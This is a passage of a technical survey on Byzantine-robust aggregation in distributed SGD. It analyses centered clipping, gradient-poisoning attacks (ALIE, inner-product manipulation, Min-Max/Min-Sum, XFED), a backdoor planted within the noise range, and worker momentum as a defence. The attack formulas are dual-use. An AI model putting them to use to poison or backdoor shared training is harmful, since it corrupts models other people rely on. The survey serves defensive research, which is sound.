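The server can repeat the clipping step, but by default it does it once. In the five-worker example, with $u = (2,2)$ and $\tau = 2$, all the honest vectors are within distance $\tau$ of $u$. The vector (2, 50) is clipped to (2, 4), and the output is (2.2, 2.2), which is 0.45 from the honest average. If the attacker sends (1.5, 1.5) instead, the server clips nothing and outputs the plain average.

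Each step takes on the order of $nd$ operations, the same as a coordinate-wise median. The server needs only the sum of the clipped vectors, so the rule can work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the workers' messages but not the individual messages. Krum needs the individual vectors because it compares them with each other.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see when every honest vector is within $\rho$ of the starting point. Clipping at radius $\rho$ leaves the honest vectors alone, and a fraction $\delta$ of attackers can then move the average by only about $\delta\rho$. Honest vectors with random noise have no such strict limit, and the theorem for them is much weaker. For $\delta \le 0.1$, after $l$ steps,

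$$\mathbb{E}\|u_l - \bar v_S\|^2 \le 3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\,\mathbb{E}\|u_0 - \bar v_S\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2.$$

At $\delta = 0.1$ each step is guaranteed to remove only 3% of the initial error, and the remaining term is $400\rho^2$. A randomly chosen honest vector has an expected squared error of at most $\rho^2/2$. The bound of $4000\,\delta\rho^2$ is smaller than this only if fewer than one worker in 8,000 is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, so the rule may well perform far better than its guarantee. The trimmed mean satisfies the same definition with a much smaller constant. Inserting its $\kappa$ into $c = \kappa/(2\delta)$ gives $c = 3(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)^2$, or 4.2 at $\delta = 0.1$, and its proof holds for $\delta$ below one half.

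A second difficulty is the radius $\tau$, which the theorem needs to match the spread of the honest vectors. The server cannot measure this spread directly because it does not know who is honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the proof requires the noise level $\sigma$ in advance and a bound on the error of the starting point, so they leave centered clipping out of their list of resilient rules. In a test without momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1000 and found that the final accuracy was stable, so the choice may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. The starting point also matters, because the server uses the previous aggregate and an attacker can exploit this.

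Centered clipping with a fixed radius $\tau$ has no finite $\kappa$. In the counterexample of Xu and colleagues, every honest worker sends 0, the server starts from 0, and the attackers send $\tau/2$. All these values lie within the radius, so none is clipped, and the first step moves the output to $\delta\tau/2$, where it stays. The honest workers' variance is zero, so no finite multiple of it can bound this error. With $\tau = 1$ and one attacker in five, the output is 0.1, whereas Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians return 0.

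## Attacks that hide in gradient noise

A vector such as (2, 50) in the five-worker example is easy to reject because it is far from all the others. A more careful attacker sends a vector that looks like an honest one. Honest gradients differ from one another because each comes from a small random batch, so a false vector can be about as far from their average as they are without standing out.

Most of the standard attacks share one form. Every Byzantine worker sends the same vector

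$$b_t = \bar g_t + a\,p_t,$$

where $\bar g_t$ is the average of the honest gradients in round $t$, $p_t$ is a harmful direction and $a$ is a scale. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, build their attacks from this formula, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) treats two older attacks as special cases of it. In the table, $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the honest gradients in coordinate $k$, so the squares of the $\sigma_k$ add up to the gradient noise $\sigma^2$.

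| Attack | What a Byzantine worker sends | What it must know or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | A real gradient, computed on wrongly labelled data | Its own data |
| Sign flipping | Its own gradient or the honest average, reversed | Its own data, or the honest average |
| ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") | $\bar g_k - z\sigma_k$ in each coordinate $k$ | Honest average and standard deviations, $n$ and $f$ |
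| Inner-product manipulation (IPM) | $-\varepsilon\,\bar g$ | Honest average |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | $\bar g + a\,p$ with the largest scale that passes a distance test | Honest gradients |

In the worst case, the attackers see every honest gradient. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) pointed out in *A Little Is Enough* that attackers often don't need this access. If all workers draw data from the same distribution, the attackers can compute honest gradients on their own data and use them to estimate each coordinate's average and standard deviation. Five attackers would estimate a coordinate's average with a typical error of $0.45\,\sigma_k$. This error is large, but it varies randomly from round to round, while the shift the attackers add stays the same.

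### Flipping signs and labels

Sign flipping is the simplest attack on the direction of the step. If 5 of 25 workers send $-\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the honest average, the plain average of all 25 vectors is $(20-5)/25 = 0.6$ times $\bar g$, so training slows down but still moves in the right direction.

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a common version replaces label $\ell$ with $9-\ell$. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) suggests that the coordinate-wise median withstood label flipping in earlier experiments because the poisoned gradients probably fell above the honest values in some coordinates and below them in others. To move the median reliably in a coordinate, the attackers' values must all be below the honest values when the honest average is positive, and above them when it is negative.

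### A Little Is Enough

ALIE moves the median by a small amount that depends on how many attackers there are. In the version by Baruch and colleagues, workers upload trained parameters, and the attack adds $z$ standard deviations to each parameter. A worker that takes one step from $x_t$ uploads $x_t - \eta g$, so adding to the parameters is the same as subtracting from the gradient. The forged gradient is therefore $\bar g_k - z\sigma_k$.

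With 25 workers, a value becomes the median if 13 workers are at or beyond it. Five attackers supply five of these, and so need

$$s = \Big\lfloor \frac{n}{2}+1 \Big\rfloor - f = 13 - 5 = 8$$

honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out than the forged one. The other 12 of the 20 honest workers may lie on the near side. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the attackers choose $z$ so that

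$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-f-s}{n-f} = \frac{12}{20} = 0.6, \qquad z \approx 0.25.$$

Karimireddy and colleagues use this version of the formula. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* has $(n-s)/n$ instead, which gives 0.68 and $z \approx 0.47$ here. That fraction counts all 25 workers as honest, but only 20 are. On average, only 6.4 of those 20 have values more than 0.47 standard deviations from the mean on the required side, which is fewer than the attack needs.

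Even at $z = 0.25$, eight is only the average number of honest values beyond the forged one, and at least eight lie beyond it in about 58% of coordinates. In the others, the median is an honest value somewhat closer to the average, or on the other side of it. The attack becomes much stronger as the number of attackers grows, because fewer honest values need to lie beyond the forged one. With 11 attackers among 25 workers, two are enough, and $z$ rises to about 1.07.

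The same vector deceives Krum for a different reason. An honest gradient is a random distance from the average in every one of its coordinates, and over millions of coordinates these deviations add up to a squared distance of about $\sigma^2$. The forged vector is only $z^2\sigma^2 = 0.064\,\sigma^2$ from the average. Two honest vectors are therefore about $2\sigma^2$ apart, but a forged vector and an honest one are only about $1.06\,\sigma^2$ apart. With 25 workers and 5 attackers, Krum adds up the squared distances to 18 neighbours:

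- A forged vector has four identical copies at distance zero and 14 honest neighbours, for a score of about $14.9\,\sigma^2$.
- An honest vector has five forged neighbours and 13 honest ones, for a score of about $31.3\,\sigma^2$.

Krum picks the forged vector by a wide margin. A single attacker would also succeed, because its score over its 18 honest neighbours would be about $19\,\sigma^2$.

Bulyan uses Krum to choose the vectors for its second stage. If Krum admits the forged vectors, they make up a larger share of that stage than the attackers do of all workers. In one experiment by Baruch and colleagues, 12 of 51 workers were Byzantine and the second stage had only 27 vectors, so the attackers could supply 44% of them.

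An attacker can also use the permitted range to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. The attacker trains a model with the backdoor, then limits every parameter to within $z$ standard deviations of the honest average. Baruch and colleagues did this with 24% of the workers and $z = 0.2$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The global model assigned the attacker's label to between 81% and 95% of the images with the pattern under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, compared with 7% under plain averaging.

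### Inner-product manipulation

If a guarantee limits only the distance between the output and the honest average $\bar g$, the output can point the wrong way once the gradient is shorter than the permitted error. Xie and colleagues therefore proposed also requiring the inner product of the true gradient and the expected output to be nonnegative. They designed an attack to violate this requirement, in which each Byzantine worker sends $-\varepsilon\,\bar g$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$.

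If the server uses a plain average, the result is

$$\frac{(n-f)\,\bar g - f\varepsilon\,\bar g}{n} = \frac{n-f-f\varepsilon}{n}\,\bar g,$$

which reverses direction when $\varepsilon > (n-f)/f$. With 11 attackers among 25 workers, the threshold is $14/11 \approx 1.27$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the average is still 52% of its honest length and points the right way.

Krum can fail at scales far below 1.27 because it outputs a single vector rather than an average, so the attackers only need it to choose one of theirs. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with nine workers and one parameter. The six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and the three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and outputs the value with the lowest score. For a forged value, these neighbours are the other two forged values and the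 honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0. Krum therefore outputs −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

The advantage of identical copies is larger with 11 attackers among 25. Krum counts 12 neighbours, and each forged vector has ten copies at distance zero, so only two honest vectors add to its score. In a model with many parameters, each of those is at a squared distance of about $\sigma^2 + (1+\varepsilon)^2\|\bar g\|^2$. An honest vector has no such copies, and 12 honest neighbours give it a score of about $24\,\sigma^2$. The forged vectors win if

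$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\|\bar g\| < \sqrt{11}\,\sigma \approx 3.3\,\sigma.$$

When the gradient is as long as its noise, the attack works at any scale $\varepsilon$ below 2.3. The limit falls to 0.66 when the gradient is twice as long as its noise and to 0.11 when it is three times as long. A smaller $\varepsilon$ therefore lets the attack begin earlier in training, when gradients are still long. Once the gradient is more than 3.3 times as long as its noise, Krum rejects the forged vectors at every positive $\varepsilon$.

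This estimate agrees with the experiments of Xie and colleagues, in which 11 of 25 workers attacked Krum on CIFAR-10. Krum failed at small scales and even at $\varepsilon = 1$, but it resisted the attack at $\varepsilon = 10$. Their theorem covers much less than the experiments, because its guarantee that Krum reverses direction holds only if the number of honest workers exceeds $2(\varepsilon+2)^2/\varepsilon^2 + 2$, which is 884 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

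Attacks with a large scale work well against the coordinate-wise median. If attackers are one short of a majority and place all their values on one side of the honest values, the median is the honest value closest to theirs. With honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and forged values −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, while the honest average is 0.1. Xie and colleagues prove that 12 attackers among 25 participants can reverse the expected median if the true gradient is smaller than $0.29\,\sigma_k$ in every coordinate. In their experiments, the median failed at every positive scale they tried, and training stalled even at $\varepsilon = 0$, when the attackers sent only zeros.

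The names "Fall of Empires" and "inner-product manipulation" are both used for this construction, whether the scale $\varepsilon$ is small or large. *Fall of Empires* covers scales from 0.1 to 10. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses the name "Fall of Empires" for an attack at 0.1, while Karimireddy and colleagues call the attack at the same scale inner-product manipulation. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) list sign flipping and inner-product manipulation separately in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, but define both as negative multiples of the honest average. Results under these names are comparable only if the scales and the numbers of attackers match.

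### Min-Max and Min-Sum

ALIE derives its scale from the number of workers, without looking at how widely the gradients are spread in a particular round. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead look for the largest scale at which the forged vector still lies among the honest ones. The Min-Max attack maximises $a$ subject to

$$\max_{i\in\mathcal H} \|b - g_i\| \le \max_{i,j\in\mathcal H}\|g_i - g_j\|,$$

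so no honest vector is further from the forged one than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other. Min-Sum compares total squared distances:

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|b-g_i\|^2 \le \max_{i\in\mathcal H}\sum_{j\in\mathcal H}\|g_i-g_j\|^2.$$

The attackers start with a large scale $a$, then lower it when the test fails and raise it when the test passes, halving the size of the adjustment each time. Neither attack requires them to know the server's aggregation rule. If they cannot see the honest gradients, they use gradients from their own clean data instead.

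Min-Sum does not in fact need a search. Expanding the squares around $\bar g$ reduces its condition to

$$a\,\|p\| \le \max_{i\in\mathcal H}\|g_i-\bar g\|.$$

Under Min-Sum, the forged vector may be as far from the honest average as the most distant honest vector is. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as stricter than Min-Max and use this to explain why the Min-Sum attack works better against Krum. By their formulas, however, Min-Sum is sometimes the looser test. In the example with honest vectors (2, 2), (1, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 1), an attack pointing directly against the average can move 1.77 units away from the average under Min-Sum but only 1.33 under Min-Max.

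They tried three directions for $p$: the reversed average scaled to length one, the reversed signs of the average, and the negative standard deviations that ALIE uses. The choice greatly affects the damage. In an attack tailored to Krum on MNIST, reversed signs lowered accuracy by 24.1 percentage points, while the reversed unit vector raised it by 4.7 points. Attackers can find a good direction by simulating the attack on their own data. For example, 20 attackers among 100 workers simulate a federation with 20 honest workers and 4 attackers. The direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most damage in the real run.

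### How small shifts add up

Standard deviations are always positive, so ALIE pushes each parameter in the same direction every round. It is a time-coupled attack, meaning that its distortion is small in any single round but keeps the same direction across rounds.

Suppose a parameter's true gradient is zero, its honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1, and the step size is 0.01. Averaging 20 honest gradients leaves random noise of about 0.22, which moves the parameter by about 0.0022 in one round. If the aggregation rule lets through an ALIE shift of 0.25, the shift moves the parameter by 0.0025, which is hard to tell from noise. Over 10,000 rounds, the random movements mostly cancel and reach only about 0.22, because they grow with the square root of the number of rounds, while the shifts add up to 25.

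On a curved loss the drift eventually stops. If the loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}x^2$, the true gradient is $\mu x$, and a constant shift of size $h$ moves the model until $\mu x = h$, where the aggregate is zero but the loss is $h^2/(2\mu)$ above its minimum. A smaller step size only delays this outcome. With $h = 0.25$ and $\mu = 0.01$, the model settles 25 units from the optimum with an excess loss of 3.1. On a non-convex loss, the model also settles where the true gradient equals the shift. If the rule outputs the forged vector every time, this point is not stationary, and $\|\nabla F\|^2$ there is about $z^2\sigma^2$, or $0.064\,\sigma^2$ for 5 attackers among 25.

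Under inner-product manipulation, each step increases the loss for as long as Krum keeps choosing $-\varepsilon\,\bar g$. On the same quadratic loss, the distance from the optimum grows by a factor of $1+\eta\varepsilon\mu$ per round. At $\eta\mu = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is 0.1% per round, which doubles the distance in about 700 rounds. But the gradient also grows relative to the noise as the distance increases, and Krum eventually rejects the forged vectors, so the attack can keep the model away from the optimum but does not make it diverge. By the estimate for 11 attackers among 25, Krum rejects them when the gradient is about three times its noise.

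To measure the effect of an undiluted, persistent shift, Baruch and colleagues removed the defence and had every worker shift its parameters by $z$ standard deviations. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4% at $z = 0.5$ and to 20.9% at $z = 1$. On MNIST, an easier task on which honest workers disagree less, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%. Plain averaging with 24% attackers dilutes a shift of 1.5 standard deviations to 0.36, which is why the undefended average outperformed every robust rule against ALIE in their tests, although a single attacker using a cruder method could have destroyed it.

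### A lower bound for permutation-invariant methods

Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that permutation-invariant defences cannot remove this kind of error. They call a defence permutation-invariant if reshuffling the vectors among the workers, with a different shuffle in each round, does not change its result. Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all have this property. Server momentum built on one of these rules has it too, because the server stores only its past aggregates, not which worker sent each vector.

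For every permutation-invariant method, the theorem says, there is a $\mu$-strongly convex problem with gradient noise at most $\sigma^2$ on which the model after $t$ rounds has an expected excess loss of order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

provided that $\delta n \ge 4(1+\log t)$. Here $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. Strongly convex problems are normally easy.

The proof constructs two problems with one parameter that look the same to the server. Let $q = \delta/6$.

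1. In the first problem, every worker is honest. Each one independently sends $\mu x - \sigma/\sqrt q$ with probability $q$, and $\mu x$ otherwise. The rare values are genuine and contribute to the true gradient, which is $\mu x - \sigma\sqrt q$. The minimum is at $x = \sigma\sqrt q/\mu$.
2. In the second problem, every honest worker sends exactly $\mu x$, and the minimum is at $x = 0$. The Byzantine workers imitate the first problem. In each round they draw a random number of rare values from the same distribution and send that many copies of $\mu x - \sigma/\sqrt q$.

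The imitation works as long as the first problem never produces more rare values in a round than there are attackers. On average it produces one sixth as many, and the condition on $\delta n$ keeps the number within this limit in all $t$ rounds with probability at least one half. When it does, the server receives the same collection of numbers in both problems, so a permutation-invariant method gives the same answer in both. That answer cannot be close to both minima, which are $\sigma\sqrt{\delta/6}/\mu$ apart.

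The median, for example, ignores the rare values and ends at 0 in both problems. This is the correct minimum in the second problem, where there are attackers, but it is wrong in the first, where every worker is honest. A plain average solves the first problem but fails on the second.

In the first problem the rare values come from different workers in different rounds, whereas in the second they always come from the same group, at most a fraction $\delta$ of all workers. A server that can link each worker's messages across rounds could therefore tell the two problems apart. The theorem does not show how to use these links, or that every method with memory succeeds.

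The result also guarantees only one bad problem for each method, and the same method may converge on many others. The bound is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so larger batches lower it. Karimireddy and colleagues mention divergence when they summarise their findings, but the bound is a constant error for any fixed problem, although it grows without limit as $\mu$ falls. The constants in the proof give a guaranteed error of only about $\delta\sigma^2/(96\mu)$.

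The usual experiments have too few attackers to meet the theorem's condition. For 1,000 rounds, the theorem requires at least 32 attackers, or 160 workers if 20% are Byzantine. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, it covers only one round. The theorem explains how time-coupled attacks can succeed, but it does not predict the accuracy losses seen in small simulations.

### Accuracy losses, then and now

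In the first tests of ALIE, with 20% of 51 workers Byzantine and $z = 1$, Baruch and colleagues reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These losses are relative to an accuracy of 59.6%, so the remaining accuracies were roughly 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of the workers Byzantine. Baruch and colleagues trained with a momentum factor of 0.9 but did not study its effect. In a later test without worker momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues found that ALIE lowered accuracy by 20% to 60% for every robust rule they tried, including their own centered clipping.

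Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then showed that attacks could do much more damage than ALIE. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, 10 of them malicious. The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost when the attackers can see the honest gradients. In the last column, the attackers also know the server's rule and choose the scale that does the most damage under that rule.

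| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The tailored attack reduces Krum's accuracy to 9.9%, about what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Min-Max and Min-Sum work almost as well when the attackers cannot see the honest gradients. With the trimmed mean, for example, the accuracy lost to Min-Max falls only from 41.6 to 38.7 points. Attacks do less harm when the server samples 10 of the 50 workers in each round, because some rounds contain few or no attackers, which interrupts the accumulation.

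The ALIE attack even raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points on Purchase, a data set of shopping records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to a regularising effect of the small perturbation. Another likely reason is that the forged vector lies close to the average of many gradients, so it is less noisy than the single honest gradient Krum would otherwise choose.

In 2026, Malinovsky and colleagues tested the attacks against stronger defences. They trained two image models on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds, with 5 Byzantine workers among 25 and very unequal data across workers. All runs used worker momentum with $\beta = 0.9$, and the server averaged the vectors in pairs before applying RFA. The table shows test accuracy when the step is the aggregate scaled to a fixed length and when it is only the sign of each coordinate.

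| Model and step | No attack | Sign flipping | ALIE | IPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fixed length | 49.0% | 34.8% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-18, signs | 54.3% | 41.6% | 43.3% | 47.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, fixed length | 42.4% | 34.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% |
| ViT-Tiny, signs | 46.2% | 35.7% | 45.8% | 40.3% |

ResNet-18 lost 11 to 15 points under ALIE, which had no measurable effect on ViT-Tiny. Sign flipping, the crudest of the three attacks, did substantial damage in all four rows. A ranking of attacks on one model may not hold for another. The standard attacks still hurt a system that combines a robust rule with worker momentum. Malinovsky and colleagues also included a mimic attack, in which the attackers copy an honest worker.

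Fixed attacks can also make a weak defence look adequate. Using Muon, an optimiser that reshapes the aggregated momentum before each step, Malinovsky and colleagues found that averaging all the vectors matched or beat RFA under the milder attacks. They then let the attacker try four candidate vectors on the current RFA rule before choosing one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging and from 88.1% to 36.5% with RFA, even though the attacker had chosen its vector against RFA.

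Most of these attacks assume that the Byzantine workers coordinate in every round. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, doubt that this is realistic for phones, since an attacker with 20% of a million devices would have to synchronise 200,000 of them unnoticed. In their attack, each compromised device computes an honest update, adds a preset harmful direction and chooses the scale from the sequence of global models it has received. It exchanges no messages with the other devices and has no access to other workers' updates or the server's aggregation rule. Mouri and colleagues report that the attack got past eight defences on six data sets and did more damage than six existing attacks, so a server cannot rely on finding identical copies of a forged vector.

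## Momentum at the workers

Attacks such as ALIE are hard to detect because the malicious updates stay within the noise of the honest gradients. Larger batches reduce that noise but require more computation, whereas worker momentum reduces it by reusing gradients that the workers have already computed.

### The algorithm

Before training, the server chooses a step size $\eta$, a momentum factor $\beta$ and an aggregation rule $A$, and sends $\beta$ to the workers. Each honest worker sets its stored average to zero. Every round $t$ then has five steps:

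1. The server sends the current model $x_t$ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker draws a new batch and computes the gradient $g_{i,t}$.
3. It updates its stored average to $m_{i,t} = \beta m_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}$ and uploads the result. A Byzantine worker uploads any vector it likes.
4. The server computes $R_t = A(m_{1,t},\dots,m_{n,t})$.
5. The server updates the model to $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta R_t$.

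Setting $\beta = 0$ gives robust aggregation without momentum, and momentum does not change the size of the uploads. The server cannot check whether a Byzantine worker's vector is an average of gradients. However, false vectors never enter an honest worker's stored average, so they can influence later rounds only through the model.

### How much noise momentum removes

Suppose all honest workers draw data from the same distribution, and write each gradient as the true gradient plus noise, $g_{i,t} = \nabla F(x_t) + u_{i,t}$. Unrolling the recursion gives

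$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\sum_{s\ge 0}\beta^s\,\nabla F(x_{t-s}) \;+\; (1-\beta)\sum_{s\ge 0}\beta^s\,u_{i,t-s}.$$

All the honest workers compute gradients on the same sequence of models, so the left-hand sum is identical for all of them. They differ only in the noise, whose long-run variance is

$$(1-\beta)^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\cdots)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

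Noise in one round affects the model on which a worker computes its next gradient, so the noise in different rounds is not fully independent. The variances still add, because the noise in a new batch has mean zero regardless of earlier rounds, which makes the cross terms between rounds vanish on average. This argument depends on measuring vectors by their Euclidean length. Malinovsky and colleagues, whose optimiser requires a different norm, calculate the variance in Euclidean length and then convert the result.

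The table shows the effect of $\beta$ once the averages have settled. The ALIE columns assume 25 workers, including 5 attackers who can shift each coordinate by about 0.25 standard deviations. The drift is for a parameter whose gradients have a standard deviation of 1, with a step size of 0.01 and an aggregation rule that lets the whole shift through.

| $\beta$ | Noise variance of an honest message | Batch increase with the same effect | ALIE shift per coordinate | ALIE drift in 10,000 rounds | Average age of the gradients, in rounds |
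|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\sigma^2$ | none | $0.25\,\sigma_k$ | 25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | $0.053\,\sigma^2$ | 19 times | $0.057\,\sigma_k$ | 5.7 | 9 |
| 0.99 | $0.0050\,\sigma^2$ | 199 times | $0.018\,\sigma_k$ | 1.8 | 99 |
| 0.999 | $0.00050\,\sigma^2$ | 1,999 times | $0.0056\,\sigma_k$ | 0.56 | 999 |

At $\beta = 0.99$, ALIE can move the parameter only 7% as far as it could without momentum. On the quadratic loss with curvature 0.01, the excess loss the attack can sustain falls from 3.1 to 0.016.

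The drift is still larger than the random movement caused by honest noise, which is about 0.22 over the same 10,000 rounds. Momentum hardly changes that figure, because each gradient still contributes its full weight to the model, only spread over more rounds. $\beta$ would have to be about 0.9998 to reduce the drift to the level of the noise, and higher still in a longer run, because the drift grows faster than the noise. The convergence theorems therefore let $\beta$ approach 1 as the number of rounds increases.

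### Detection and damage

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the defence works because averaging shrinks honest noise but not a perturbation that points the same way in every round, so the perturbation becomes easy to detect. This is true if $\beta$ is large enough and the attackers keep sending the shift they would have used against plain gradients. Krum with 5 attackers among 25 workers is again an example. At $\beta = 0.9$ a forged vector scores about $1.6\,\sigma^2$ and an honest one $1.9\,\sigma^2$, so Krum still picks the forged one. At $\beta = 0.99$ the forged vector scores $0.97\,\sigma^2$ and the honest one $0.18\,\sigma^2$, so Krum picks an honest vector. Krum switches from forged to honest vectors at a $\beta$ of about 0.92.

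Attackers who know about the momentum can scale their shift down to match the smaller spread. All the distances then shrink by the same factor, and Krum, which only compares distances with one another, picks the forged vector just as it did without momentum. In this case momentum limits the damage the forged vector can do but doesn't help the server find the attackers.

Inner-product manipulation is harder to adapt. The forged vector $-\varepsilon\,\bar m_t$, where $\bar m_t$ is the average honest momentum, is $(1+\varepsilon)\|\bar m_t\|$ away from the honest average, a distance that does not shrink with the noise. With 11 attackers among 25 workers and no momentum, Krum selects the forged vectors when this distance is below about $3.3\,\sigma$. The limit falls to $0.76\,\sigma$ at $\beta = 0.9$ and to $0.24\,\sigma$ at $\beta = 0.99$. The attack can therefore begin only late in training,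 when the gradient is small.

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), which made the first empirical case for worker momentum, also started from the ratio of noise to gradient length. Early guarantees for Krum and similar rules hold only while this ratio is low enough. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) calls this the variance-to-norm ratio condition and points out that it is sufficient but not necessary. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the guarantee for Krum required the gradient to be longer than $11.3\,\sigma$. If the true gradient stays about the same from round to round, momentum lowers this threshold to $2.6\,\sigma$ at $\beta = 0.9$ and $0.8\,\sigma$ at $\beta = 0.99$.

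El Mhamdi and colleagues describe their method as increasing the variance but reducing the ratio of standard deviation to length. Undamped momentum can do both. At $\beta = 0.9$, the undamped sum has 5.3 times the variance of a single gradient. If past gradients point in the same direction, the sum is also ten times as long, so the ratio falls by a factor of 4.4. If the gradient reverses direction every round, the sum is only about half as long as one gradient, and the ratio rises by a factor of 4.4. Momentum therefore helps most when the model moves steadily in one direction.

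### The cost of old gradients

A momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ consists of gradients that are 99 rounds old on average, computed on earlier models. Smoothness limits the resulting error. One step along a gradient changes the gradient by at most a fraction $\eta L$ of its length, so as a rough estimate the average momentum can be wrong by

$$\eta L\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

of the gradient's length. With $\eta L = 0.01$ this is 9% at $\beta = 0.9$ but 99% at $\beta = 0.99$, which is enough to make the momentum useless as an estimate. Reducing the step size tenfold brings the error at $\beta = 0.99$ back to about 10%. Heavier averaging thus requires smaller steps, with $1-\beta$ roughly proportional to $\eta L$.

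Momentum also causes difficulty at the start of training. If workers begin with an average of zero, their first message is only $1-\beta$ times a gradient. At $\beta = 0.999$, the weights on the gradients add up to only 0.55 after 800 rounds, so the model moves slowly for a long time. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this in their theorem by having each worker send its first gradient without scaling it by $1-\beta$. The first messages are then as noisy as they would be without momentum, and at $\beta = 0.99$ the variance of this initial noise takes about 230 rounds to fall to 1% of its starting value.

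### The proof of 2022

Farhadkhani and colleagues turn the balance between noise and old gradients into a convergence proof. They split the server's step into the true gradient and two errors:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla F(x_t) + e_t + r_t\big), \qquad e_t = \bar m_t - \nabla F(x_t), \qquad r_t = R_t - \bar m_t.$$

The deviation $e_t$ is the distance between the average honest momentum $\bar m_t$ and the current gradient, and it would exist even without attackers. The aggregation error $r_t$ is the difference between the aggregation rule's output and $\bar m_t$. It depends on the drift between workers, which is how far each honest momentum is from $\bar m_t$. Raising $\beta$ reduces the drift but tends to increase the deviation.

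For the drift, they prove that after an initial period

$$\mathbb{E}\|m_{i,t}-\bar m_t\|^2 \le 2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\Big(1+\frac{1}{n-f}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

The exact long-run value, when every gradient has variance $\sigma^2$, is $\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\big(1-\frac{1}{n-f}\big)\sigma^2$, so their bound is a little more than twice as large as necessary. A rule with resilience coefficient $\lambda$ then satisfies

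$$\mathbb{E}\|r_t\|^2 \le 8\lambda^2\,(n-f+1)\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

The deviation follows a recursion:

$$e_t = \beta e_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\big(\bar g_t - \nabla F(x_t)\big) + \beta\big(\nabla F(x_{t-1})-\nabla F(x_t)\big).$$

Each round multiplies the old deviation by $\beta$ and adds a little new noise and the change in the true gradient since the previous round. Smoothness limits that change to $\eta L\|R_{t-1}\|$.

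The usual way to prove convergence is to show that the expected loss falls in every round. Here it may not, because a large deviation can send the model uphill for a while. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore track a Lyapunov function, a single quantity that combines the loss with the squared deviation:

$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[2F(x_t) + \frac{1}{8L}\|e_t\|^2\Big].$$

A deviation of $e_t$ can raise the loss part of $V$ by about $3\eta\|e_t\|^2$ in the next round, counting the small corrections from smoothness. At the same time, the averaging shrinks the old deviation and so lowers the other part of $V$ by $\frac{1-\beta^2}{8L}\|e_t\|^2$. The two effects cancel if

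$$1-\beta^2 = 24\,\eta L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \beta = \sqrt{1-24\,\eta L}.$$

At $\eta L = 0.001$ this gives $\beta \approx 0.988$. What remains is

$$V_{t+1}-V_t \le -\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 + 3\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|r_t\|^2 + \frac{(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2}{8L(n-f)}.$$

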